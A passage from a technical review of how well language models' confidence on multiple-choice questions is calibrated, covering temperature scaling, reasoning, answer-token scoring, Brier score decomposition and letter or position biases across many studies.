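Post-training doesn't always ruin calibration. In the survey, the Llama 3.1 models had much lower calibration errors than the Llama 3 models, with very similar accuracy. Xiao and colleagues also found Meta's own 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 decently calibrated, so they left it out of their study of how to repair calibration. They chose four notably miscalibrated models, with ECEs between 14 and 20 percent, so these figures don't describe a typical chat model.

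### Repairing the letters with temperature

If post-training mainly exaggerates differences between the logits, dividing them all by a single number, the temperature, can restore calibration. Suppose a model gives 0.95 to its preferred letter and divides the rest equally among the other three. At a temperature of 2.5, the preferred letter's probability drops to 0.63. It is still the most probable letter, so accuracy doesn't change.

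Kadavath and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. Its letter probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on three different question sets. A single temperature could not have done this if reward training had changed the probabilities in a different way for every question. But they described the test as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

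Later work found that the best temperature can differ greatly between tasks. A study by He and colleagues tested several ways to correct the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using only five questions with known answers for each task. The fixed temperature of 2.5 did well overall but wasn't the best for every task. Choosing the temperature from the five answers was unreliable and sometimes made calibration worse, because a model's accuracy on five questions is a poor estimate of its accuracy on the rest.

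They got better results by choosing the temperature that brought the chat model's letter probabilities closest to those of the base model, instead of comparing the chat model with the right answers. Of the methods they tried, only this one improved calibration on all seven tasks.

Luo and colleagues developed this into a method that needs no answer key. They set the temperature using only questions on which the base and chat models choose the same letter, because matching the base model on the other questions only pushes the temperature up. Suppose the base model gives B a probability of 0.60 and C only 0.10, while the chat model prefers C. The 0.60 is an estimate for B, so it can't be used to judge how likely C is to be right. Luo and colleagues prove that if the base model gives the chat model's choice less than an equal share of the probability, the best match for that question is an infinite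 temperature, which makes all letters equally likely.

The two models can come from different companies. The method reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 21.2 to 7.0 percent with Google's Gemma 3 12B base model as the guide, and to about 8 percent with base models from Meta and Alibaba.

This reasoning has a weak point, because a base model may be calibrated over all questions without being calibrated on those where a stronger model agrees with it. For example, of the answers it gives with 0.70 confidence, perhaps 85 percent are right when GPT-4o chooses the same letter and far fewer when it doesn't. The base model's confidence is then too low on the questions used to set the temperature. But that temperature also applies to the questions where the models disagree, and GPT-4o is probably less accurate on those, so the two errors may partly cancel. The problem may still exist, but the method's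 good results suggest it is manageable.

Xiao and colleagues compared adjusting the temperature with retraining. They fine-tuned their four models with ordinary log loss on the correct letters of 3,000 questions, then tested them on 2,000 other questions from the same three sources and on ARC-Challenge, which they hadn't used for training. The figures are ECEs in percent.

| Model | Same sources: no repair | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC: no repair | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
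|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 13.3 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

Fine-tuning calibrated the models better than temperature scaling on questions from the same sources, as we would expect from the log-loss argument, since the models were now learning from the right letters of similar questions. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning was much better for two models and slightly worse for the other two. More training with log loss didn't always improve calibration, though. When Xiao and colleagues also trained a model to predict the text of the questions, its accuracy rose to 90 percent, but it was poorly calibrated unless they added a separate penalty for calibration error.

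### Confidence after written reasoning

So far the letter has been the model's whole answer, but chatbots often write out their reasoning before they choose, and the letter's probability then depends on that reasoning. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured the effect on MMLU with seven post-trained models. They compared asking each model for only a letter with asking it to reason in at least three steps first.

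Reasoning made the models more accurate, but all seven also became more confident, and their confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. The ECE rose for five models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where it went from 0.11 to 0.28. It fell slightly for GPT-4o, from 0.13 to 0.11, and for the smaller GPT-4o mini, from 0.21 to 0.18.

Fu and colleagues then looked only at questions on which a model chose the same letter with and without reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is the same in both conditions, so any change in calibration must come from the model's confidence. With reasoning, the ECE rose for all seven models, including GPT-4o, whose ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.09. GPT-4o's small overall improvement in calibration therefore came from questions on which reasoning changed its answer.

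To see what goes wrong, suppose a model's reasoning reaches the right letter 70 percent of the time, and the model always gives a probability of 0.98 to whichever letter its reasoning has reached. Its confidence is 0.98 and its accuracy about 0.70. For a letter such as B, the probability given the question alone is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

P(B | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(B | question, reasoning)

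When a model reasons before answering, the probability it gives a letter after one piece of reasoning is conditional on that reasoning. It leaves out the chance that the model would have reasoned its way to a different letter.

Text prediction may even encourage overconfidence after reasoning. A worked solution in a textbook nearly always ends with the answer it has just derived, and that answer is usually right, so near-certainty about the letter is a good prediction after such a solution. A model's own reasoning contains more mistakes, but it indicates a letter just as clearly. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues leads to a related conclusion, because a model that needs to work out its answer can't predict that answer before it starts.

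In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the probability of the model's answer rose even though its reasoning contradicted that answer. The model had to pick which of four options was not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It wrote that bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, was a symptom, and then chose it as the one that wasn't. The choice was right, and its probability was about 10 percentage points higher than without the reasoning. In another example, a coherent but mistaken argument led to a wrong letter with a probability of 94 percent, while correct reasoning typically led to more than 99 percent. The probability may therefore still carry some information about whether an answer is right after the model has reasoned, though two selected examples are weak evidence.

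All seven models in this study were post-trained, so the study can't separate the effects of reasoning and post-training. It also doesn't include models trained specifically to reason at length. Plaut and colleagues couldn't test two early models of this kind, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, because the company's interface didn't provide the models' probabilities.

### When the first token isn't the answer

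A different problem arises if the evaluator reads the letter probabilities at the start of a response that doesn't begin with an option letter. A chatbot may open with "Sure" or decline to answer. The four letters still have probabilities at that position, and normalizing makes them add up to 1, but they may have little to do with the answer that follows.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable letter at the first token with the answer that six post-trained models wrote. On MMLU, with an instruction to give only a single letter, the two differed on 9.0 percent of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and on 51.4 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The Llama model's written answers were correct on 41.0 percent of questions, but its most probable letters were correct on only 34.9 percent. It answered none of the questions on moral scenarios, refusing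 each time, although there was still a most probable letter for each refusal.

On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch reached 66.2 percent. When Wang and colleagues added a made-up example ending in "Answer: C" to the prompt, C was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's most probable first letter about 85 percent of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. A calibration test based on the first token would have measured the effect of the example more than the model's views. In a follow-up study, *Look at the Text* (2024), written answers were more stable than first-token choices when the researchers altered the questions. The two were about equally stable only in a Mistral model whose first token matched its written answer.

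This mismatch doesn't explain the overconfidence that Plaut and colleagues measured, because they used the probability at the position where the model wrote its letter. But it makes a chatbot's first-token calibration score hard to interpret unless the evaluator has also checked how often the first-token letter matches the response.

The most extreme mismatch occurs when a model reasons before answering but the evaluator still scores the first character of its output. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, this cut the measured accuracy of five models by 72 to 88 percent of its original value, leaving all five below the 25 percent expected from guessing. One repair was to search the text for the final answer. Another was to add "Final answer:" after the reasoning and let the model choose only among the four letters, which on average recovered slightly more accuracy than the models had lost.

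The second repair also gives a new letter probability, in the right place and for the answer the model has reached. But because this probability comes after the reasoning, it has the same problem Fu and colleagues found, and may be close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

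## What the short, visible list of answers contributes

A lettered question differs from an open one in four ways that might help calibration:

- The prompt shows the options before the model chooses.
- Each answer is a single token.
- The researcher rescales the probabilities so that the valid letters add up to 1.
- The list is short, and exactly one option counts as right.

These features usually occur together, so a good calibration chart can't show which of them matters. A few studies change one or two of them, and others keep them all but still find poor calibration.

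### Seeing the options before choosing

Kadavath and colleagues considered it crucial to show the model the options. Without a list, the probability for one answer is divided among its possible wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so they would not expect that probability to be calibrated. A list also shows what kind of answer the question calls for. The options for "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" could be cities or countries, and a model that isn't shown them has to allow for both.

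They expected this but did not test it, since the alternative format they tried also listed the options. Many evaluations hide the options by using a method called cloze scoring. The researcher appends each option separately to the question and computes its probability as a continuation. Each prompt leaves out the other options, so the model can't compare them and, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out, their order can't influence the score.

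Being able to compare the answers seems to improve a model's accuracy. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) found that OpenAI's Codex generally answered much more accurately with a lettered list than with cloze scoring. But higher accuracy doesn't imply better calibration, so this result supports Kadavath and colleagues' claim only indirectly.

The list's position also matters. When *Mind the Gap* put the options before the question instead of after it, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on MMLU fell from 63.9 to 48.0 percent, and its ECE rose from 0.50 to 2.74 percent, even though the prompt contained the same information. One possible reason is that these models process text from left to right, so they process options that come first without knowing the question. An ECE of 2.74 percent is still low, so the change hurt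 accuracy much more than calibration.

### One token per answer

The format that Kadavath and colleagues compared with letters is the default in BIG-bench. For the question about moons, it would look like this:

```
Question: Which is the largest moon in the solar system?
choice: Ganymede
choice: Titan
choice: Callisto
choice: Europa
Answer:
```

When the model had to write out an answer such as "Ganymede" in full, its calibration was poorer than when it answered with a letter. The options are visible in both formats, so visibility can't explain the difference. The cause must be the labels, the longer answers, or both, and this comparison can't show which.

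Longer answers create a scoring problem that doesn't arise with single letters. Suppose "Ganymede" takes three tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and "Titan" takes one token with a probability of 0.2. Multiplying the token probabilities gives 0.125 for Ganymede and 0.2 for Titan. Taking the average per token (the geometric mean) gives 0.5 and 0.2, which puts Ganymede ahead instead. If these were the only two options, the rescaled probability of Ganymede would be 0.38 by the first method and 0.71 by the second.

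Researchers have no agreed way to compare the probabilities of answers written out in full. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (2024) compares several scores, including ones that correct for an option's length or for how probable it is without the question, and finds that the results depend on which score is used. Option letters avoid this problem because they are all the same length.

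But answering with a letter adds a difficulty, because the model has to find the right answer and then connect it to its letter, a skill known as symbol binding. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes these as two separate requirements, and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* found that models differ greatly in symbol binding. A model that does this badly may fall back on a preference for certain letters. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) found that all the models it tested favored the letter A, wherever A stood in the list. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, got nearly every question right when the answer was A and nearly every other question wrong. The effect on accuracy was much weaker in Mistral and insignificant in the Llama models. Symbol binding may be one reason calibration improves with size, since a letter's probability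 can't track the right answer until the model can connect the two.

Reading the letter together with its space also helps models other than Llama 3.1. Of the 15 models that *Mind the Gap* tested on MMLU, 12 had a lower ECE with the space. For the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B, for example, ECE fell from 7.40 to 1.74 percent. The other three models had a higher ECE with the space, by at most one percentage point.

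A likely explanation is that in ordinary text the space after "Answer:" belongs to the same token as the letter. In pretraining, the model therefore learned probabilities for letters joined to their spaces, while a bare letter after a separate space was rare. In support of this, the choice of token made no difference when the researchers labeled the options with numbers, which Llama 3.1 always separates from the space. But the effect is small compared with that of post-training. After instruction tuning, Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of about 20 percent whichever token the researchers read.

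### Rescaling over the valid letters

Raw confidence is normalized confidence multiplied by the total probability of the valid letters, which we can call m, so the two part when m is well below 1. If the normalized confidence is perfectly calibrated and m is the same for every question, the raw confidence has an ECE of

(1 − m) × accuracy

Müller and colleagues measured an m of 0.24 with one prompt and 0.59 with another. For a model that is right 70 percent of the time, the formula gives a raw ECE of 0.53 for the first value and 0.29 for the second. The model's relative probabilities for the letters could be the same in both cases, and perfectly calibrated once rescaled to sum to 1.

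Karmakar and Chatterjee measured the effect of normalizing in all 125 combinations of five small post-trained models, five datasets and five prompts. Three of the datasets were classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, and two were multiple-choice tests. The median change in ECE was only 0.065, but a minority of large changes raised the average to 0.149. ECE changed by more than 0.20 in 24 percent of the combinations.

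The largest change was for Mistral 7B on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Its ECE fell from 0.891 with raw probabilities to 0.066 with normalized ones. Normalizing can only raise confidence, so the model must have been right about nine times in ten while its raw confidence was close to zero.

The change also depended on the prompt. It averaged 0.085 when the researchers moved the instruction ahead of the question and 0.247 when they added three solved examples. The second figure is surprising because solved examples raised the letters' total probability in the base models that He and colleagues tested. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that the examples spread the probability over other tokens before the answer. Their models were post-trained, which may be why the examples had a different effect.

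Normalizing doesn't always improve calibration. Suppose an overconfident model has a normalized confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.70, and gives the letters 74 percent of its probability. Its raw confidence is about 0.70, which matches its accuracy only because the probability it gives to other tokens offsets its overconfidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee averaged the size of the changes, ignoring direction, so the figure of 0.149 measures how much the choice to normalize matters, not how much normalizing helps.

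Setting aside uncertainty about the format, whether the choice among the letters is calibrated depends on the model. He et al. assume that this choice is calibrated in base models, because of the calibration they had observed.

Normalizing the letters' probabilities can work even when they are very small, as long as the researcher can read the letters' logits. *Mind the Gap*, which uses the logits directly, reports an ECE of just 0.91 percent on MMLU for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model. The normalized letter probabilities of the 27-billion-parameter version, which Müller and colleagues had to leave out, may well have been calibrated too.

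### A few options, one of them right

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) found that having few possible answers does not make calibration easy, even though it leaves few ways to be wrong. The researchers turned facts into statements, one for each candidate answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". The model assigned a probability to each whole statement, and the researchers rescaled these to add up to 1 across the candidates. The test therefore has a closed answer set and rescaling, but the model doesn't see a list of options and its answers aren't single tokens.

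Most of the 29 models were overconfident. Using bins with equal numbers of predictions, the calibration error was 0.077 for the base model of Google's first-generation Gemma 7B and 0.299 for Meta's OPT-125M, also a base model. Rescaling probabilities over a closed set of answers was clearly not enough to calibrate them.

Some of this overconfidence came from relying on a single wording. The researchers also phrased each fact five ways and averaged the confidence across them, counting the confidence as zero for any wording that led to a different answer. This reduced the error of the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT from 0.154 to 0.024.

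One experiment varied the length of the list by drawing smaller sets, starting with two answers, from the 60 candidate answers to each fact. In models with fewer than a billion parameters, calibration error fell substantially as the list grew. Accuracy and confidence both dropped, but confidence dropped faster.

Confidence has to fall when candidates are added, because each one takes a share of the total probability. If a model gives one statement eight times the probability of each alternative, its confidence in that statement is 8/9, or 0.89, with two candidates, 0.67 with five and 0.30 with twenty. Accuracy falls for a different reason, so it need not fall at the same rate. A longer list is more likely to contain a wrong statement that the model rates as more probable than the right one.

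Adding candidate answers didn't always improve calibration. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and for BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so adding a few candidates made calibration worse. In larger models the benefit was smaller and ended after 15 to 20 candidates.

Results on a second dataset, FACTOR, suggest that the length of the list matters more than the facts on it. FACTOR has four options per question, and calibration errors were much higher on it than on the researchers' own test. When the researchers cut their own lists to five candidates, the difference almost vanished. GPT-2 Large had an accuracy of 49.0 percent and a calibration error of 0.33 on the shortened lists, while the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT had 49.3 percent and 0.323 on FACTOR.

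So a short list is unlikely to be what makes the letter probabilities well calibrated. Large base models are calibrated on MMLU with only four options, a number that went with high errors in Kissling and colleagues' test. However, the models in that test couldn't see the options, and a short list may be less of a problem for a model that can compare them directly.

It is probably more important that lettered benchmarks are designed to have exactly one right option, so a model doesn't have to split its probability among several correct answers. Suppose a question has three equally good answers and a model gives each a probability of 0.3. Its confidence in whichever answer it gives is 0.3, but it is right nine times in ten. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) observed this pattern in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model. Accuracy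 rose with the number of correct answers, while confidence fell under most methods of measuring it.

### When all of this is in place and calibration still fails

Kadavath and colleagues found one such failure in their own base models when they replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", which was correct whenever the option it replaced had been. Accuracy dropped sharply and calibration for that option became much worse, although the prompt still listed the options, each still had a one-token label, and most MMLU questions still had exactly one correct option. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and giving it 20 solved examples didn't help.

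The researchers tried "none of the above" because it requires a model to judge whether each of the other options is good enough to be right at all, while ordinary options only require it to compare several concrete answers. The calibration of the option-letter probabilities seems to depend on the easier task of comparing.

Models can also fail when the prompt states the odds. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences about someone blindly drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The next word should be "red" with a probability of 50.3 percent, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7 percent. Calibration here means matching the stated odds, but the result would also be overconfident in the usual sense, because a model that gave "red" 99.7 percent on every such draw would be right only about half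 the time.

The researchers tested 12 chat models on 165,000 problems about colors and told them to match their probabilities to the numbers. They scored each model by the distance between its probabilities and the correct ones, where 0 is perfect. The models scored between 0.30 and 0.55, worse than the 0.15 scored by a simple rule that always gives 70 percent to the more common color. Irrelevant details, such as which color came first, swayed some models. GPT-4o mini often picked the first color, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 often picked the second.

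Rescaling can't fix this, because most of the chat models already gave nearly all their probability to the two colors. Post-training probably causes much of it. On a related task, picking a number at random from a short range, the most probable number should have received 23 percent on average. The base models gave it 28 percent and the chat models gave it 66 percent. But the base models were worse at keeping to the format. On the color problems they gave the two valid words only 30 to 54 percent of their probability, so the researchers focused on the chat models.

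More recent models have the same problem. Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), an update from the same research group, covers GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the last two with reasoning turned off. None was calibrated: GPT-5.2 always chose the more common color, with almost complete certainty, and the small version of GPT-4.1 almost always chose the first one listed.

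### Stated confidence on the same questions

If the list of options were enough to produce calibration, it should also help when a model states its confidence in words or numbers. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. After each answer, they asked the model for the probability that the answer was right. The table gives the ECE of the normalized letter probabilities and of the stated confidence.

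| Model | Accuracy | ECE, letters | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. The most striking case was Llama 3.2 3B, whose letter probabilities were fairly well calibrated but whose stated confidence was above 80 percent on answers that were right less than a quarter of the time. The request included 0.8 as an example reply, which may have influenced the models. But when the researchers asked for a percentage instead, with 75 percent as the example, all five models remained overconfident and four changed by less than 10 points.

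On the easier tests, stated confidence was usually about as well calibrated as the letters, and sometimes better. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a similar dependence on difficulty in 11 models of different sizes. Across all their question sets, the models stated an average confidence of 88 percent and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but nearly all of them were underconfident on simple science questions. This happens when stated confidence varies less than accuracy from test to test.

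Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with normalized letter probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The letter probabilities were higher, and the stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. This doesn't contradict the results on MMLU-Pro, because these models reasoned in writing before giving the letter, which the researchers note biases the letter's probability.

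*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test, shows how much models can differ on a single set of lettered questions. In the test, 15 models gave an answer and a probability for each of 200 newly written four-option questions. Some questions could not be answered without inside information, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25 percent would get a Brier score of 0.1875.

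Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, and an ECE of 0.344. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question. A model that states its confidence therefore need not be overconfident. All 15 models had the same lettered options, so the differences between them must come from the models themselves.

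### What each feature can explain

The visible list best explains why we can read a letter's probability as confidence in an answer at all. It fixes the wording of each answer and turns the question into a comparison between them, which "none of the above" disrupts. None of these studies hid the list while keeping everything else the same, so we can't say how much calibration a base model would lose without it.

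Single-token labels make the probabilities easy to compute and remove the effect of an answer's length. These labels probably account for part of the advantage over the default BIG-bench format. They help only if the model can connect letters with answers, and they can't make it prefer the right letter.

Rescaling explains why a model that rarely starts its answer with an option letter can still look calibrated, and why two studies of the same model can get different results. But it doesn't change the ratios between the letters' probabilities. If a model assigns A nine times the probability of B when the two are equally likely to be right, A will still be nine times as probable as B after rescaling.

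Because each question has exactly one right answer, probability isn't divided among several correct ones, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over the options is calibrated even though its answers are no better than chance. The shortness of the list doesn't seem to help in any other way.

Together, these features make it possible to cleanly measure a model's preferences among the answers. Those preferences come from training, so the same lettered questions can yield an ECE below 2 percent for a base model and about 20 percent for its post-trained version.

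## How a model can be calibrated while knowing little

A model that knows nothing can have an ECE of zero, so a low ECE doesn't show that a model is accurate or that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Three models with no calibration error

Suppose three models answer a large set of four-option questions, with the options shuffled so that each letter is correct a quarter of the time.

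- The guesser gives every option a probability of 0.25 and picks one at random.
- The sorter knows the answers to half the questions and gives those answers a probability of 1. On the other half it does the same as the guesser.
- The averager picks the same answers as the sorter but can't tell which of them are guesses. It always gives its choice 0.625 and each other option 0.125.

The sorter is right on all of the questions it knows and a quarter of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 62.5 percent. The averager has the same accuracy, and its confidence is also 62.5 percent. The Brier scores in the table use the original definition, which adds up the squared differences over all four options.

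| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 25% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Sorter | 62.5% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.375 |
| Averager | 62.5% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |

The sorter's confidence is 1 for 80 percent of its right answers. The other 20 percent tie with the wrong answers at 0.25, so the AUROC is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. Someone using the sorter can rely on its certain answers and look up the others, but the averager's confidence doesn't show which answers to check.

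### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate these qualities in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). First, group the questions on which a model gave the same four probabilities. For each option, let p be the probability the model gave it, f the share of the group's questions on which it was right, and b the share of all questions on which it was right. Then

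Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- Calibration error is the sum of (p − f)² over the four options, averaged over all questions.
- Resolution is the sum of (f − b)², averaged in the same way.
- Uncertainty is the sum of b(1 − b).

With shuffled options, b is 0.25 for every letter, so the uncertainty is 4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75 for all three models. Their calibration errors are all zero, so their scores differ only because of resolution. The guesser's resolution is zero. The sorter gives the right answer a probability of 1 on half of the questions. The sum for those questions is (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.75, so its resolution is half of that, 0.375. The averager's resolution is (0.625 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0.125 − 0.25)² = 0.1875. Subtracting each resolution from 0.75 gives the scores in the table.

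The ECE is much like the first term and doesn't measure resolution. Calibration error is also easier to fix than poor resolution. In a guide to verifying weather forecasts, the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always fix reliability (their word for calibration) but can't improve resolution. If a model's answers at 0.95 are right 70 percent of the time, we can read 0.95 as 0.70. This relabeling can't turn the averager into the sorter, because the averager gives every answer the same confidence.

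The statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg defined precisely what it means for one forecaster to be better informed than another, a relation they called sufficiency. Roughly, a forecaster is better informed if we could produce the other's forecasts from hers without knowing anything more about the events. We can produce the averager's forecasts from the sorter's by keeping the sorter's choice and always giving it a probability of 0.625, but we can't produce the sorter's forecasts from the averager's. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) generalizes this idea and shows that being better informed improves resolution for the Brier score and other proper scores, such as log loss.

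The simpler Brier score, which covers only the chosen answer, can be misleading. Its uncertainty term is a(1 − a), where a is the model's own accuracy, so the term differs between models. The guesser scores 0.1875 on this version and the averager scores 0.234, which is worse, even though the averager is right two and a half times as often. Five models in *Confidence Bench* scored worse than 0.1875, but that alone doesn't show that they knew less than a guesser.

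### Errors that cancel between subjects

A model can also have a low ECE because its overconfidence in one subject cancels its underconfidence in another. Suppose it answers 100 law questions and 100 trivia questions, all with a confidence of 0.70, and gets 55 of the law questions and 85 of the trivia questions right. Over all 200 questions, its accuracy is 0.70 and its ECE is zero. But its ECE is 0.15 in each subject, and a lawyer who relied on the overall figure would trust the model's answers to law questions too much.

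*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) looked for this effect in LLaMA-65B, a base model from Meta. The model looked well calibrated on MMLU as a whole, but its ECE was higher in most of the 57 subjects than overall. For one mix of five subjects, the combined ECE was 0.02, while the ECE for virology was about 0.07.

Some of this difference is expected. With the same bins, the combined ECE can't exceed the weighted average of the subjects' ECEs, because combining subjects can cancel gaps but can't enlarge them. Small samples also raise the ECE. MMLU has fewer than 200 virology questions, so even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of about 0.09 on them by chance, which makes the virology result weak evidence of miscalibration. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the MMLU samples are small, and report the same pattern on XNLI, a larger test in which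 a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

Their attempt to fix the problem is better evidence that the subjects really differ. They trained a second model to read 20 questions without answers, from a mix of subjects, and predict how to adjust LLaMA-65B's confidence for that mix. This reduced the average ECE on such mixes from 0.109 to 0.074, while the best single temperature for all subjects reduced it only to 0.099. The training and test mixes came from the same 57 subjects, so the second model may have learned some quirks of these particular questions.

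### Answering without the question

Letter probabilities can also reflect information that has little to do with the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the options without the question, after a few solved examples in the same form. They used ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy was significantly higher than always picking the most common letter would give. The biggest gain was 33 percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HellaSwag, which got 58.5 percent right.

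The researchers tested three explanations:

- Memorization. They kept the question but replaced all four options with the right answer, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do well. This and two similar tests gave no strong evidence of memorization.
- Clues in single options. The models judged each option on its own as true or false. On ARC and MMLU, this didn't fully account for their accuracy, so they probably also compared the options with each other.
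- Guessing the question. The models wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. In a sample of 43 cases where Llama 2 wrote an answerable question and chose the right option, 42 percent of its questions had the same meaning as the original.

Newer models can do the same. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models, again without the questions, in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. On MMLU, GPT-4.1 got 45.7 percent right when it answered directly and 48.8 percent when it reasoned first. For GPT-5 Mini, the figures were 42.6 and 49.2 percent. All the models did much better on MMLU when they could see the questions.

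The highest options-only scores for 2026 models come from a Ukrainian exam for appeal court judges. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, removed every item that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. On the 8,128 remaining items, GPT-5.6 got 51.5 percent right without the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49.3 percent. With the questions, GPT-5.6 got 95.8 percent right on a sample of 400. Most of the 18 models that were not used to choose the items gained little or nothing from the options alone.

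The wording of the options helps explain how a model can beat chance without seeing the question. One item asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions". A wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which isn't the law's wording. A model that knows the legal code can spot this without the question, so its success reflects knowledge of law. On another legal test, where the options only refer to statements in the question, such as "i and iii", accuracy without the question was no better than chance.

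### Favorite letters and positions

A model's preference for a certain letter or position is less informative than the wording of the options. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave models 1,000 MMLU questions on which each letter was right 250 times. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model chose A for 34.6 percent of them and D for 15.8 percent. Its accuracy on MMLU was 53.1 percent with the options in their original order, 68.2 percent when the researchers moved every right answer to A, and 41.2 percent when they moved them all to D.

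The researchers changed the option labels for GPT-3.5 Turbo to find out whether models favor certain letters or certain positions, and measured how much its accuracy varied with which option was correct. The standard deviation was 5.5 points with normal labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels, and 1.0 with no labels. They concluded that the letters were a main cause of the variation, although position also mattered in some models. Letters seem to matter less in Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Ovcharov hid the questions, it chose the first option about 9 percent of the time with Latin letters, 10 percent with Cyrillic letters, and 9 percent with numbers.

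The bias is still common in models with downloadable parameters. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), Ok, Park and Lee tested 41 of them on 12 sets of questions. On the sets with at least three options, accuracy varied by 16.7 points on average, depending on which letter was right. They also gave MMLU questions to GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and detected no preference for any letter. Reordering the options changed the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra about as often as asking the same question twice did. For GPT-6 Luna, reordering changed answers slightly more often than repetition did.

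Other tests of strong models mostly had similar results. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 98 percent of 1,037 law school admission questions correctly, whether or not the options were shuffled. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which uses questions about videos, found that position bias was smaller in the strongest models but still present.

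But a model that is right 98 percent of the time has few chances to show a bias. Ovcharov created many more by hiding the question, and placed the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the right answer in a given position equals how often it picks that position, so the four accuracies add up to 1. A total above 1 means the model used the content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 12.2 percent right with the answer first and 65.0 percent with it last, and its four accuracies added up to 1.43, so it had a strong position bias but also used the content. GPT-5.6 was right about half the time in every position, for a total of 2.01.

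### When such cues spoil calibration

These studies of hidden questions and favorite letters measured accuracy rather than calibration, but we can infer how calibration would work. A model lowers its log loss by using any cue that helps predict the next letter and by matching its probabilities to the cue's reliability. If the option that stands out is right 45 percent of the time in the training text, a model with no other information should give it a probability of 0.45. The model will then be calibrated on any test where the cue is equally reliable.

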